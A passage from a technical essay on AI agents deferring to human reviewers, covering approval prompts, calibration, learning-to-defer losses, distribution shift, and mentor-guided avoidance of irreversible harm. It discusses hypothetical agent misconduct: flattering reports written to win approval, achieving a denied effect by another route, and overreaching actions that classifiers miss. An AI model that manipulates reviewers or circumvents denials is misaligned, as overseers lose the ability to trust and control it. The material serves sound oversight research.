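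Neither model includes mistakes by the reviewer, and the fatigue models don't include a queue. A real reviewer with a long queue is likely to be both slow and careless, so one more question probably does more harm than either kind of model predicts.

### Reviewers judge what the agent tells them

A reviewer's miss rate depends partly on the question. "Stop machine i-4471?" will get more mistaken approvals than a question that mentions the finance department's nightly report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of its reports, because they showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. Even a short command can be opaque, since a user who approves running a script approves everything in it and may never have opened it.

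*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, identify the exact action, and describe its consequence in combination with earlier steps. The combination matters in cases like the two backup machines, where shutting down either one alone is harmless but shutting down both is harmful. Reviewers should also be able to check the request's claims. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also make clear whether the action is reversible.

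But a fuller explanation gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the reviewer. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages from the input to its automated classifier so that they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. Including those messages and the tools' output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A human reviewer can't work from bare commands as the classifier does. A separate program could describe the effects instead, or the agent could link each claim to something the reviewer can open, such as the machine's job schedule.

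#### Advice that doesn't aim at a yes

Drexler argued that if training rewards an AI system for the results of its advice, the system gets no reward unless the client accepts the advice, so it benefits from understating costs and risks. He proposed that developers instead optimise the advice for the results it would have if the client accepted it.

Suppose one of the cloud agent's plans would save 20 units if carried out. The reviewer approves it 60% of the time after a plain report of its side effects, and 95% of the time after a flattering one. If the agent's score is the average saving achieved, the plain report scores 12 and the flattering one 19. If the score is the saving given approval, both score 20, because the expected result of carrying out a plan doesn't depend on how likely the reviewer is to approve it. The agent then gains nothing by writing the flattering report.

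Drexler also suggested that such a system offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. The cloud agent would then present the shutdown and the detour side by side and let the reviewer choose.

Even if the argument holds and the system has one less reason to mislead, its assessment may be inaccurate. Drexler acknowledged that the assessment is limited by the system's competence and that the options may still be bad. If the agent doesn't know about the nightly report, even an honest summary won't mention it.

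The condition can also easily fail in practice. If training gives a score of zero to every plan the reviewer rejects, the comparison is again 12 against 19. To avoid this, the developers would have to leave rejected plans out of the score or estimate what those plans would have achieved. If the score counts the savings but not the harm to a colleague, the agent will still propose plans that hurt the colleague, even if it describes them fairly.

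Drexler worried mainly about competition. If developers succeed by selling the systems whose output people like best, the market rewards appealing advice even when no system aims to manipulate anyone. A company could create the same pressure if it judged its agents by how many of their plans reviewers approve.

### Keeping a record of what the reviewer approved

An approval can also go wrong after the reviewer gives it, because the agent may change the plan or treat the approval as covering something else. Anthropic's classifier initially missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

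Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose making the approval a condition of the action itself. The agent doesn't hold the password or key needed for an irreversible action. A separate program holds it, and acts only if it finds a record showing that:

- the plan passed through every review it needed
- the approval was given under the policy now in force
- the action is exactly the one the reviewer saw
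- any reuse of an earlier approval meets the policy's conditions.

The record also keeps the evidence the reviewer saw. In the cloud example, the agent couldn't use approval to stop one machine as approval to stop another, and the company could later check whether the engineer had seen the job schedule.

Reusing old approvals would reduce the number of questions, but people don't always repeat their decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse on past records, requiring a close match between the old case and the new one. In code review, only 0.9% of cases matched. In translation, 16.8% matched, but the reviewer had decided differently the second time in about a third of those. For writing suggestions, 72% matched, and 38% of those decisions differed. Some of these differences may come from context that the matching left out.

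A looser rule, which skipped review of short translations that passed automatic checks, did worse. Reviewers had changed about 63% of the additional translations it let through. A valid record shows that someone approved this action on this evidence, but it doesn't show that the approval was correct.

Rejections need records too. *Let the Agent Do It?* examines what it means to deny an action when the agent can achieve the same thing another way. If the engineer refuses to let the agent stop a machine because that would destroy the report, the agent might delete the machine's disk instead and destroy the report anyway. A record that only forbids stopping the machine wouldn't prevent this, so it should also name the effect the engineer rejected, the loss of the report.

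## What happens when the agent's probabilities are wrong?

The cost rule compares the objection probability q with two limits, so an error in q matters only if it puts a plan on the wrong side of one of them. Near the lower limit of 0.022, even small errors can do that. With a reviewer who never errs:

- If the true q is 0.04 and the agent reads it as 0.02, it proceeds. That costs 2.0 units on average, while asking would have cost 1.2, so the error loses 0.8 units.
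- If the true q is 0.01 and the agent reads it as 0.03, it asks. That costs 1.05 units, while proceeding would have cost 0.5, so the error loses 0.55 units.

The agent loses at most 1 unit by asking an unnecessary question, since that is the amount deducted for a review, but it can lose far more by failing to ask. If it estimates q at 0.02 when the true value is 0.24, it loses 9.8 units, and it would lose about 118 if the harm were 500 instead of 50.

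### Bias, misranking and confident errors

An agent can rank its plans correctly and still give them all probabilities that are too high or too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju analysed the simplest case, in which an agent overstates its chance p of being right by the same amount μ every time. (If it understates p, μ is negative.) The agent should escalate when p < τ*, where τ* is the threshold, but it instead escalates when p + μ < τ*, or equivalently when p < τ* − μ. The bias therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by μ.

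Theorem 2 states that expected cost increases with the size of the agent's bias, μ. An overconfident agent acts on cases with p between τ* − μ and τ*, where escalating would have had a lower expected cost, and a larger bias adds more of these cases. An underconfident agent escalates cases in which acting would have had a lower expected cost.

The loss increases only if some plans lie in the affected range. In the week with 900 plans at q = 0.01 and 100 at q = 0.31, an agent that understates q by 0.02 makes the same decisions as before and still loses 705 units. An agent that overstates q by 0.02 asks about all 1,000 plans and loses 1,200 units, so it gains nothing from being able to tell the plans apart.

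The company can correct this kind of error completely by moving the limits. If it knows that its agent overstates q by 0.02, it can raise both limits by 0.02. If the agent always reports half the true q, the company can halve the limits.

A wrong ranking is harder to correct. Suppose the agent gives 100 finance machines a q of 0.01 and 100 test machines a q of 0.10, but the true values are reversed.

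| What the agent asks about | Loss |
|---|---|
| Test machines only (its current rule) | 605 |
| Nothing | 550 |
| All 200 machines | 255 |
| Finance machines only | 200 |

The company can get any of the first three results by moving the threshold, but not the last, because a threshold low enough to include the finance machines also includes the test machines.

Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number so that its confidence matches its accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that such corrections bring the probabilities closer to the truth but do not fix errors in how the model ranks cases, because they preserve the order of the cases. Changing the order takes new information, for example from other features of each case or from several models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that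 the two kinds of error can interact, since a model that estimates the true probabilities better will also tend to rank its own answers better.

Confident errors, which are different from bad luck, are the worst kind of misranking. If the agent gives 900 plans a q of 1% and nine turn out to be objectionable, its probabilities were right. But if each week it also gives a q of 0.1% to each of 20 plans that stop machines belonging to a new reporting system, and half of those plans are objectionable, its probabilities for them are far too low.

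Proceeding with these 20 plans loses 500 units a week. Asking about them would lose only 70, saving 430. But a threshold low enough to catch them would also send the 900 safe-looking plans to the reviewer, which would lose 495. Lowering the threshold would therefore leave the company 65 units a week worse off.

An overall check can miss large errors on particular groups of cases. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments, so no single threshold could correct both errors.

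### A fault built into a standard loss

So far the wrong probability has been q. An agent may also misjudge the reviewer, and one common training loss makes this likely. In the extra-class loss from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, if a is the reviewer's chance of being right, the best value of the output for "ask" is

s = a / (1 + a), so a = s / (1 − s).

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time should produce an s of 0.487, and a perfect reviewer an s of exactly 0.5. Higher values don't correspond to any possible accuracy, but the network can output an s of nearly 1. At s = 0.55, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 122%. Even when s is valid, an error of 0.01 near 0.5 changes the estimated accuracy by about four percentage points.

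In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. For 39.4% of the 10,000 test images, the network estimated the expert's accuracy at above 100%.

Estimates above 100% are still too high after being rounded down to 100%, since this expert was never right more than 75% of the time. After rounding, the expected calibration error was 7.58%. This measure groups cases by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group.

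#### How deferral can be right when the probabilities aren't

The system asks whenever "ask" has the largest output, whatever its exact value. Verma and Nalisnick give the example of a perfect expert and a classifier that can only guess between two labels. The ideal outputs are 0.25 for each label and 0.50 for "ask". A network that produced 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 would make the same correct decision, although the expert's accuracy calculated from those outputs would be 4,900%. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often ends at solutions like this, which work well but don't minimize the loss.

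The loss is still Bayes-consistent, because s never exceeds 0.5 at the true minimum, so a company that only wants to know whether to defer may never notice the problem. Saketos and colleagues likewise judge their system by the extra loss from its deferral decisions rather than by its calibration error.

The values matter when the company uses them in a later calculation, such as adding the price of a review after training. Suppose a reviewer misses 25% of objectionable effects and falsely objects to 25% of acceptable ones, but the rounded estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is 100%. For the machine that may produce the nightly report, with q = 0.24, the agent calculates that asking has an expected cost of 2.2 units, so it asks. The true expected cost is 5.85, so the agent should have taken the detour, which costs 5.

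#### Separate questions for each output

Verma and Nalisnick's solution is to replace the single choice among all the outputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, an approach called one-versus-all. For side effects, the network would estimate separately whether "acceptable" is the right label, whether "objectionable" is, and whether the reviewer will be right. The loss on one case is

−log p_y − log(1 − p_other) − log p_rev if the reviewer was right, and

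−log p_y − log(1 − p_other) − log(1 − p_rev) if the reviewer was wrong.

Here p_y is the output for the correct label, p_other the output for the wrong one, and p_rev the output for the reviewer. Each output lies between 0 and 1 and ideally equals the probability it estimates. For the test machine from earlier, the ideal outputs are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95. The agent asks the reviewer because 0.95 is the largest, as it would under the extra-class loss, but now 0.95 is also the probability that the reviewer is right. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is Bayes-consistent too.

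In the CIFAR-10 test, the method reduced the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. Another test used photographs of skin lesions and a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time and had patient information that the classifier lacked. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's errors fell from 26.7 to 8.0. On skin lesions, hate speech and pictures of galaxies, the whole system was about as accurate as before, or more accurate.

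One drawback is that the label outputs no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all methods may do worse when data is scarce or one class is much rarer than the others. A review log in which 4% of plans are objectionable has both problems.

#### A softmax that treats "ask" differently

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) showed in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the extra-class loss produces unbounded estimates of the reviewer's accuracy because it is symmetrical, not because it uses a softmax function, which one-versus-all avoids. The loss treats "ask" as one more label, interchangeable with the rest, even though the labels' probabilities must add up to 100% and the reviewer's accuracy isn't part of that total. They proved that every consistent loss of this symmetrical kind produces an unbounded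 estimate, and that the estimate can be bounded only by modifying it, such as by rounding values above 100% down to 100%.

Their own loss keeps the softmax but makes it asymmetric. If e_y is the exponential of the score for label y, and e_ask is the exponential of the score for "ask", the outputs are

p_y = e_y / (sum over the labels)

p_rev = e_ask / (e_ask + sum over the labels − largest label).

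For the test machine, exponentials of 9 for "acceptable", 1 for "objectionable" and 19 for "ask" give outputs of 9/10, 1/10 and 19/(19 + 10 − 9) = 0.95. These are the right probabilities, and the two label outputs add up to 1. Subtracting the largest label exponential makes the reviewer's output the largest exactly when "ask" has the largest score. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy for the label plus a yes-or-no loss for whether the reviewer was right, and is also Bayes-consistent.

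The table compares the three losses, in percent. The first two tests use records of human answers, and the third uses a simulated expert who is right 75% of the time on 60 of 100 classes. Cao and colleagues capped the extra-class estimates at 100%.

| Test | Extra-class | One-versus-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: calibration error | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hate speech: handled without asking | 70 | 77 | 82 |
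| Noisy photographs: calibration error | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| Noisy photographs: handled without asking | 26 | 22 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100: calibration error | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100: handled without asking | 60 | 80 | 93 |

The asymmetric softmax also made the fewest errors in all three tests. It seems the better choice for a company that trains its own classifier, mainly because it defers to humans less often.

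A calibration error of 8% is still substantial, though. If the reviewer's miss rate were 8 points higher than the agent believed, asking about the nightly-report machine would cost 0.86 units more than the agent calculated. The cost rule also needs separate rates for misses and false objections, but both losses estimate only overall accuracy.

### When conditions change

Accurate probabilities can become wrong when the agent's work changes. Researchers call this change distribution shift. The mix of plans may change, for example if plans involving finance machines go from a tenth of the total to a third. Or the mix may stay the same while the right answers change, for example if the finance department moves its reports to machines that used to be idle.

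Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested both kinds of shift on systems that sort users' requests by topic and decline the ones they are unsure about. Each system used labelled cases to obtain a statistical guarantee that at least 90% of its answers were right. When the researchers raised the share of requests that fitted none of the topics to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers were right without any adjustment.

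Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to the kinds of old labelled cases that have become more common. With weights based on the exact new mix, 93.5% of the system's answers were right, but it answered only 45.5% of requests. A real company would have to estimate the mix. With estimated weights, the system answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were right, which is below the target.

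Reweighting doesn't help when the right answers change. The researchers simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so there was nothing to base new weights on. At 5% severity, fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but only by roughly halving the share of requests answered, to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the system declined every request.

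They also tried a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and raised an alarm if something seemed to have changed. It detected a 2.5% shift in the right answers within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, the system has already acted on many wrong answers.

#### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

If the agent became less confident in unfamiliar conditions, it would defer to humans more often, which would limit the damage. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images, adding simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise. As the distortion got worse, the benefit of declining the least confident 10% of answers shrank to zero. For the most overconfident models, declining those answers made the rest slightly less accurate. Under the heaviest cloud, the models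 were right 15% of the time on average and were still overconfident.

Deferral couldn't catch these errors because the models were as confident about them as about their correct answers. The cloud agent has the same problem with the new reporting system. Even if it asked about the 400 plans it was least sure about, instead of 100, it would still miss the 20 dangerous ones.

The usual corrections did little. After temperature scaling fitted on clear images, models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images still had a calibration error of about 40% under moderately heavy cloud. Combining several classifiers helped somewhat, though it made calibration worse for one model under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian process, which is a more cautious type of classifier, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. That makes it a poor choice for an agent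 that mostly works in familiar conditions.

These results may be too pessimistic for agents built on language models. Lehmann and colleagues trained only a small layer on top of each model, and an image classifier cannot look up what a cloud is hiding. An agent may be able to read the documentation of a new reporting system, if it realises the system is new.

#### Deferral methods built for change

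In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) argues that existing deferral methods generally degrade under distribution shift and deliberate attack. An attacker may try to send cases to a weaker decision-maker, drive up costs or overload the human experts. Montreuil and co-workers developed a training method and proved that it recovers the ideal deferral rule even when an attacker has altered the inputs. However, this kind of defence seems unlikely to help when the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as with the reports that moved to idle machines.

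Methods that don't change the original model are quicker to update. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* reports that its method performed well across combinations of datasets and corruptions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a trained deferral rule to decide when to ask, and picks an expert based on the mistakes each has made before. After a change, a company could collect new calibration cases instead of retraining, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply until it has collected them.

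### Which remedy for which error?

#### Recalibration

To recalibrate an agent, the company groups past plans by the q the agent gave them and replaces each q with the share of plans in that group that turned out to be objectionable. If 4% of the plans marked 2% were objectionable, the agent should read 2% as 4%. This removes bias, and it doesn't need to be very precise near the limit, where mistakes matter little.

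Recalibrating each category separately can also correct part of the ranking. In the example with the two groups of machines, it would raise q for the finance machines to 0.10 and lower it for the test machines to 0.01, reducing the loss from 605 to 200. The order within each group stays the same.

It is hard to collect enough labels for each category. Priye and colleagues calculated how many cases a system needs for an 80% chance of certifying that its error rate is below 10%, when the true rate is 5%. One group needs 179 cases, while fifty groups certified together need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. A cloud company that checks 18 plans a week that the agent didn't ask about would need 24 years to collect 450 for each of fifty kinds of side effect. Even then, a 10% error rate would be far too high. The company should probably use a few broad categories.

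#### Random audits

Recalibration also requires labels for plans the agent didn't ask about, which the review log lacks. Random audits supply them, and are the only remedy here that can reveal an error the agent is confident about before somebody complains. But audits can take a long time to find one. The agent carries out 920 plans a week without asking, including the 20 for the new reporting system. With 18 audits a week, the reviewer would take five or six weeks on average to see one of the new system's objectionable plans, and the company would have lost more than 2,500 units by then.

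A single objection wouldn't prove much either, because the 900 ordinary plans include nine objectionable ones a week, and the audits would find those almost as often.

Auditing the first few plans of any new kind would be much faster. If half the plans for the new system are objectionable, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first five is. The agent needs a way to recognise a new kind of plan, and it clearly can't rely on its own confidence for this. Lehmann and colleagues suggest measuring how far a case lies from the training cases in the model's internal representation, although they didn't test whether this improves deferral. For the cloud company, a list of systems the agent has never touched might be enough.

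#### Wider asking bands

The company can also have the agent ask about plans slightly outside the limits, in case its estimates are wrong. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to do this. Suppose outcomes could be worse than the data suggests by up to α. A policy that commits to one of two options risks losing α, while one that picks at random risks only α/2. So protecting against the worst case is equivalent to giving the policy a bonus of α/2 for abstaining.

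Guarding against the worst case can cause large losses in ordinary weeks. If the company lowers the cloud agent's limit by 0.02, to about 0.002, the agent asks about all 900 safe-looking plans. This loses 495 units a week if their q is 1%, but saves 315 if q has risen to 3%. The wider band therefore gives a net gain on average only if the chance of such a rise is above 61%.

Average losses depend only on the average q. If the only aim is to minimize them, an agent that can't tell whether q is 0 or 0.02 should act as if it were 0.01. Wider bands make more sense when the company especially wants to avoid the worst case, or when the answers will improve later decisions. Wider bands also don't help with the new reporting system in this example, because the agent put q for those plans at 0.001, still below the lower limit.

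#### Fixed rules

When the company can't trust the probabilities, it can have the agent ask about everything. At 1,200 units a week, this is tolerable in an emergency, but only if the reviewer stays careful through 1,000 questions, which is doubtful.

A rule for only the affected category leads to a far smaller loss. If the agent asks about every plan that touches the new reporting system, the weekly loss from those 20 plans falls from 500 units to 70. At night, when nobody can answer, the agent can take the detour every time, at a loss of 100 units. The company can lift the rule once it has enough reviews to estimate q for that category.

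Priye and colleagues use a similar default, under which any group of cases that fails certification gets no automatic answers. This default can cover most of the work. In one of their tests, an agent chose the right tool call 83% of the time, but the system could certify only 17% of its calls with a target of 90%.

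## Can asking for help prevent irreversible or unforeseen harm?

Recalibration, audits and fixed rules let a company correct its agent after people discover some of its mistakes. They are of little use if the first mistake deletes the only copy of the customer database, or if nobody realised that the harm was possible.

Many guarantees in machine learning concern average losses, and an average can improve while the total gets worse. For example, the bound of Dang and colleagues permits a total extra loss of about 100 over 1,000 cases and 10,000 over a million, ignoring constants. The average falls from 10% to 1%, but the much larger total could more easily include a single mistake that the company can't undo.

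In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses "trap" to mean a state that permanently ruins an agent's results. Most guarantees for learning algorithms either assume that there are no traps or effectively ignore the loss from entering one. For example, an agent that deleted a database on Monday can still get a perfect score on Tuesday by doing as well as possible without it. Algorithms with these guarantees often explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

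An agent can't safely learn to avoid irreversible harm by trial and error. Suppose one of two buttons brings a steady reward and the other ends all reward forever. An agent that has never pressed either can't tell which is which, and pressing one to find out could end all reward, so it has to learn from someone who already knows.

### A model in which every step has to go well

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including small-scale harm such as a serious medical error. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

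As with the risk per plan, small differences add up. Over 1,000 steps, a mentor with a payoff of 0.99999 per step has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while an agent with a payoff of 0.999 per step has a 37% chance. The agent's regret is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.62.

The agent never observes its payoffs. If it deletes a disk and nothing bad happens, it still doesn't know whether the risk of catastrophe was one in a million or one in two. It can learn only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

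Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, increases. They also want the rate of asking for help to approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. An agent that will run for more steps has to be more careful from the start.

### Why this is impossible in general

Without further assumptions, the aims of avoiding catastrophe and rarely asking for help conflict. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any agent whose rate of asking approaches zero, there are cases where the regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will face.

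The proof places the possible situations on a line and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of the agent's two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe in one section is unrelated to which is safe in the others, so the agent learns nothing about other sections from the mentor's answer in one. The dangerous action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk.

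Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If wrong actions have an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe, then after about 450,000 of them the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided it.

The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. If there are too few, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are too many, each is so narrow that the risk, which can only change gradually, cannot rise much within it. With a million sections, the agent in this example would avoid catastrophe more than 60% of the time even if it were always wrong.

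A cloud company would be in this position if knowing the right decision about one machine didn't help predict the right decision about any other. An agent with more machines than questions it could ask would then have to guess about some of them.

### When asking is enough

The negative result assumes that the mentor's decisions can follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, and that situations aren't too concentrated on a few hard cases. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, the class must meet the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension. These are standard conditions for learning when mistakes are recoverable.

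They add a condition called local generalization, which means that advice carries over to similar situations. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, π the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Using the mentor's advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. The constant L limits how quickly the risk can grow as the situations become less similar.

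Under these conditions, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, then picks one at random in proportion to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
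4. If the stored situation is similar enough, it takes the proposed action.

If the cloud agent proposes to stop a machine, it has to find a similar machine that the mentor stopped. A similar machine that the mentor kept running doesn't count.

The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each error can be. If L is 0.1 and the agent acts only within a distance of 0.01, each error adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so twenty errors add at most 2 points.

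The similarity check also leads to fewer questions over time, because the stored answers gradually cover the space of possible situations, but this can take a very long time. If situations have one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, about ten answers can cover it at intervals of 0.1. With ten such features, the same spacing takes ten billion answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the theorem's bound on the rate of asking takes 64 times as many steps with one feature and about four trillion times as many with ten.

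### Is a similar case really similar?

Local generalization is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Two machines may have the same size, owner and workload even though one holds the only copy of a backup. If the distance measure ignores backups, the mentor's permission to delete one machine will look like good evidence that the other is safe to delete.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss a medical version of this problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would fail, but a better one would treat the two spots as very different.

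That answer is logically sound, but it makes the assumption more demanding, because the measure has to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones before the agent knows which are dangerous. The algorithm needs only the distance to earlier cases, not a description of the features or the value of L. But Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that being able to measure this distance amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Adding more features to the measure could catch more hidden differences, but it also makes every case look newer, so the agent asks for help more often.

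Some assumption like this is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible even for some policies that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

### Is the mentor safe enough to imitate?

Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. Suppose a mentor causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 decisions. Over a year of 52,000 plans, the mentor has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding any catastrophe, so even an agent with no regret would almost certainly cause one. For a 99.5% chance, the mentor could cause only one catastrophe in about ten million decisions. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

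The mentor in this model chooses the action, whereas the reviewer in the cloud example judges a plan that the agent has written and may miss the danger in it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. For example, an engineer who would never think of wiping a disk to save money might still approve a long script that does so.

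Before an irreversible action, asking an engineer "What would you do with this machine?" may be safer than asking "May I run this script?", though it takes the engineer more time.

### Staying useful as well as safe

The 2024 guarantee covers only safety, so an agent could satisfy it while achieving very little. The 2025 paper extends it to reward. It compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the agent deletes the database in the first week, it scores worse in every later week when the mentor would still have had the database.

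Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a small enough total risk of catastrophe must also do nearly as well as the mentor. If the reward at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, the lost reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total extra risk, because one wrong step can at worst ruin all the steps after it. Over 1,000 steps, a total extra risk of 0.001 means losing at most about 1 unit of reward out of a possible 1,000.

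The new version also has a better bound on questions. Under this bound, the rate of asking halves after 16 times as many steps with one feature, or about four million times as many with ten. That is still far too slow for a cloud company, and Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect that starting with existing data could help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation itself. A review log could provide this data, but only for the kinds of plan it contains.

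### Assuming the worst among plausible explanations

Bayesian methods replace the distance measure with a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Cohen and Hutter's agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable hypotheses until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this pessimistic plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

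In the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. Cohen and Hutter also proved that if β is high enough, the agent probably won't be the first to cause any given event that has never happened. This holds even if nobody has described the event or labelled it as bad.

The proof uses a gloomy hypothesis that agrees with the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can favour the true hypothesis over the gloomy one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the gloomy hypothesis, so it avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

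The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the gloomy hypothesis. If that probability is 0.1%, setting β to 99.999% limits the chance of failure to 1%. At β = 95%, the formula gives 50, which is not a useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

Harmless new events trigger the same caution as harmful ones. The theorem also covers only events that a program could identify from the agent's own history. It may cover deleting the last backup, but it doesn't cover deleting a disk that the finance department started using last week if nothing the agent has seen distinguishes that disk from any other. Computing the agent's behavior is also intractable except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

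Kosoy's agent works with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent hands the decision to the advisor.

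Suppose the cloud agent thinks there is a 99% chance that a machine is obsolete and a 1% chance that it holds the only backup, which the advisor would never delete. The agent doesn't delete the machine until it has enough evidence to discard the second hypothesis. The cutoff for discarding hypotheses matters a great deal, because an agent that discards the true one too early may cause irreversible harm.

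Because Kosoy's advisor only has to choose the best action occasionally, the agent can end up performing much better than the advisor. But the agent's hypotheses must include the true one, and listing every way a machine might matter to someone is hardly easier than listing every objectionable side effect.

Later papers take the same pessimistic approach. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the most worrying hypothesis that is still plausible to derive upper limits on the probability of harm. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the idea to agents trained to stay close to an imitation of a trusted person. Unlike an ordinary imitation, a pessimistic one rules out anything the person might never do, not just what the person would definitely never do. This is safer, but the agent may need human help indefinitely.

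### Effects that the agent never predicts

As Drexler's distinction between predicting events and predicting approval implies, an agent can't ask about a side effect it hasn't thought of.

To prevent harm by asking, the agent has to foresee the effect, flag it for the reviewer, and get an answer that stops it. Suppose the agent foresees 80% of objectionable effects and flags 90% of those, and the reviewer stops 70% of the flagged ones. The share prevented is

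0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50.4%.

About 20 of the cloud company's 40 objectionable effects a week still happen. The agent fails to foresee eight, foresees three but doesn't flag them, and flags nine that the reviewer wrongly approves.

| Change | Foreseen | Flagged | Stopped | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Agent flags everything it foresees | 80% | 100% | 70% | 56% |
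| Agent foresees everything | 100% | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Reviewer never errs | 80% | 90% | 100% | 72% |

A better model of approval, or a better deferral rule, mainly improves the second column. With these numbers, even perfect flagging would prevent only two more harms a week, and perfect flagging and reviewing together couldn't prevent more than 80% of harms. A reviewer may notice an unforeseen effect when the agent asks about something else in the same plan, but only by luck.

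### Unfamiliarity as a reason to ask

The agent can still allow for effects it can't name. If eight of its 1,000 weekly plans have an unforeseen objectionable effect, it could add 0.8 percentage points to every q. This increase is below the lower limit of 2.2%, so it alone wouldn't justify asking about every plan.

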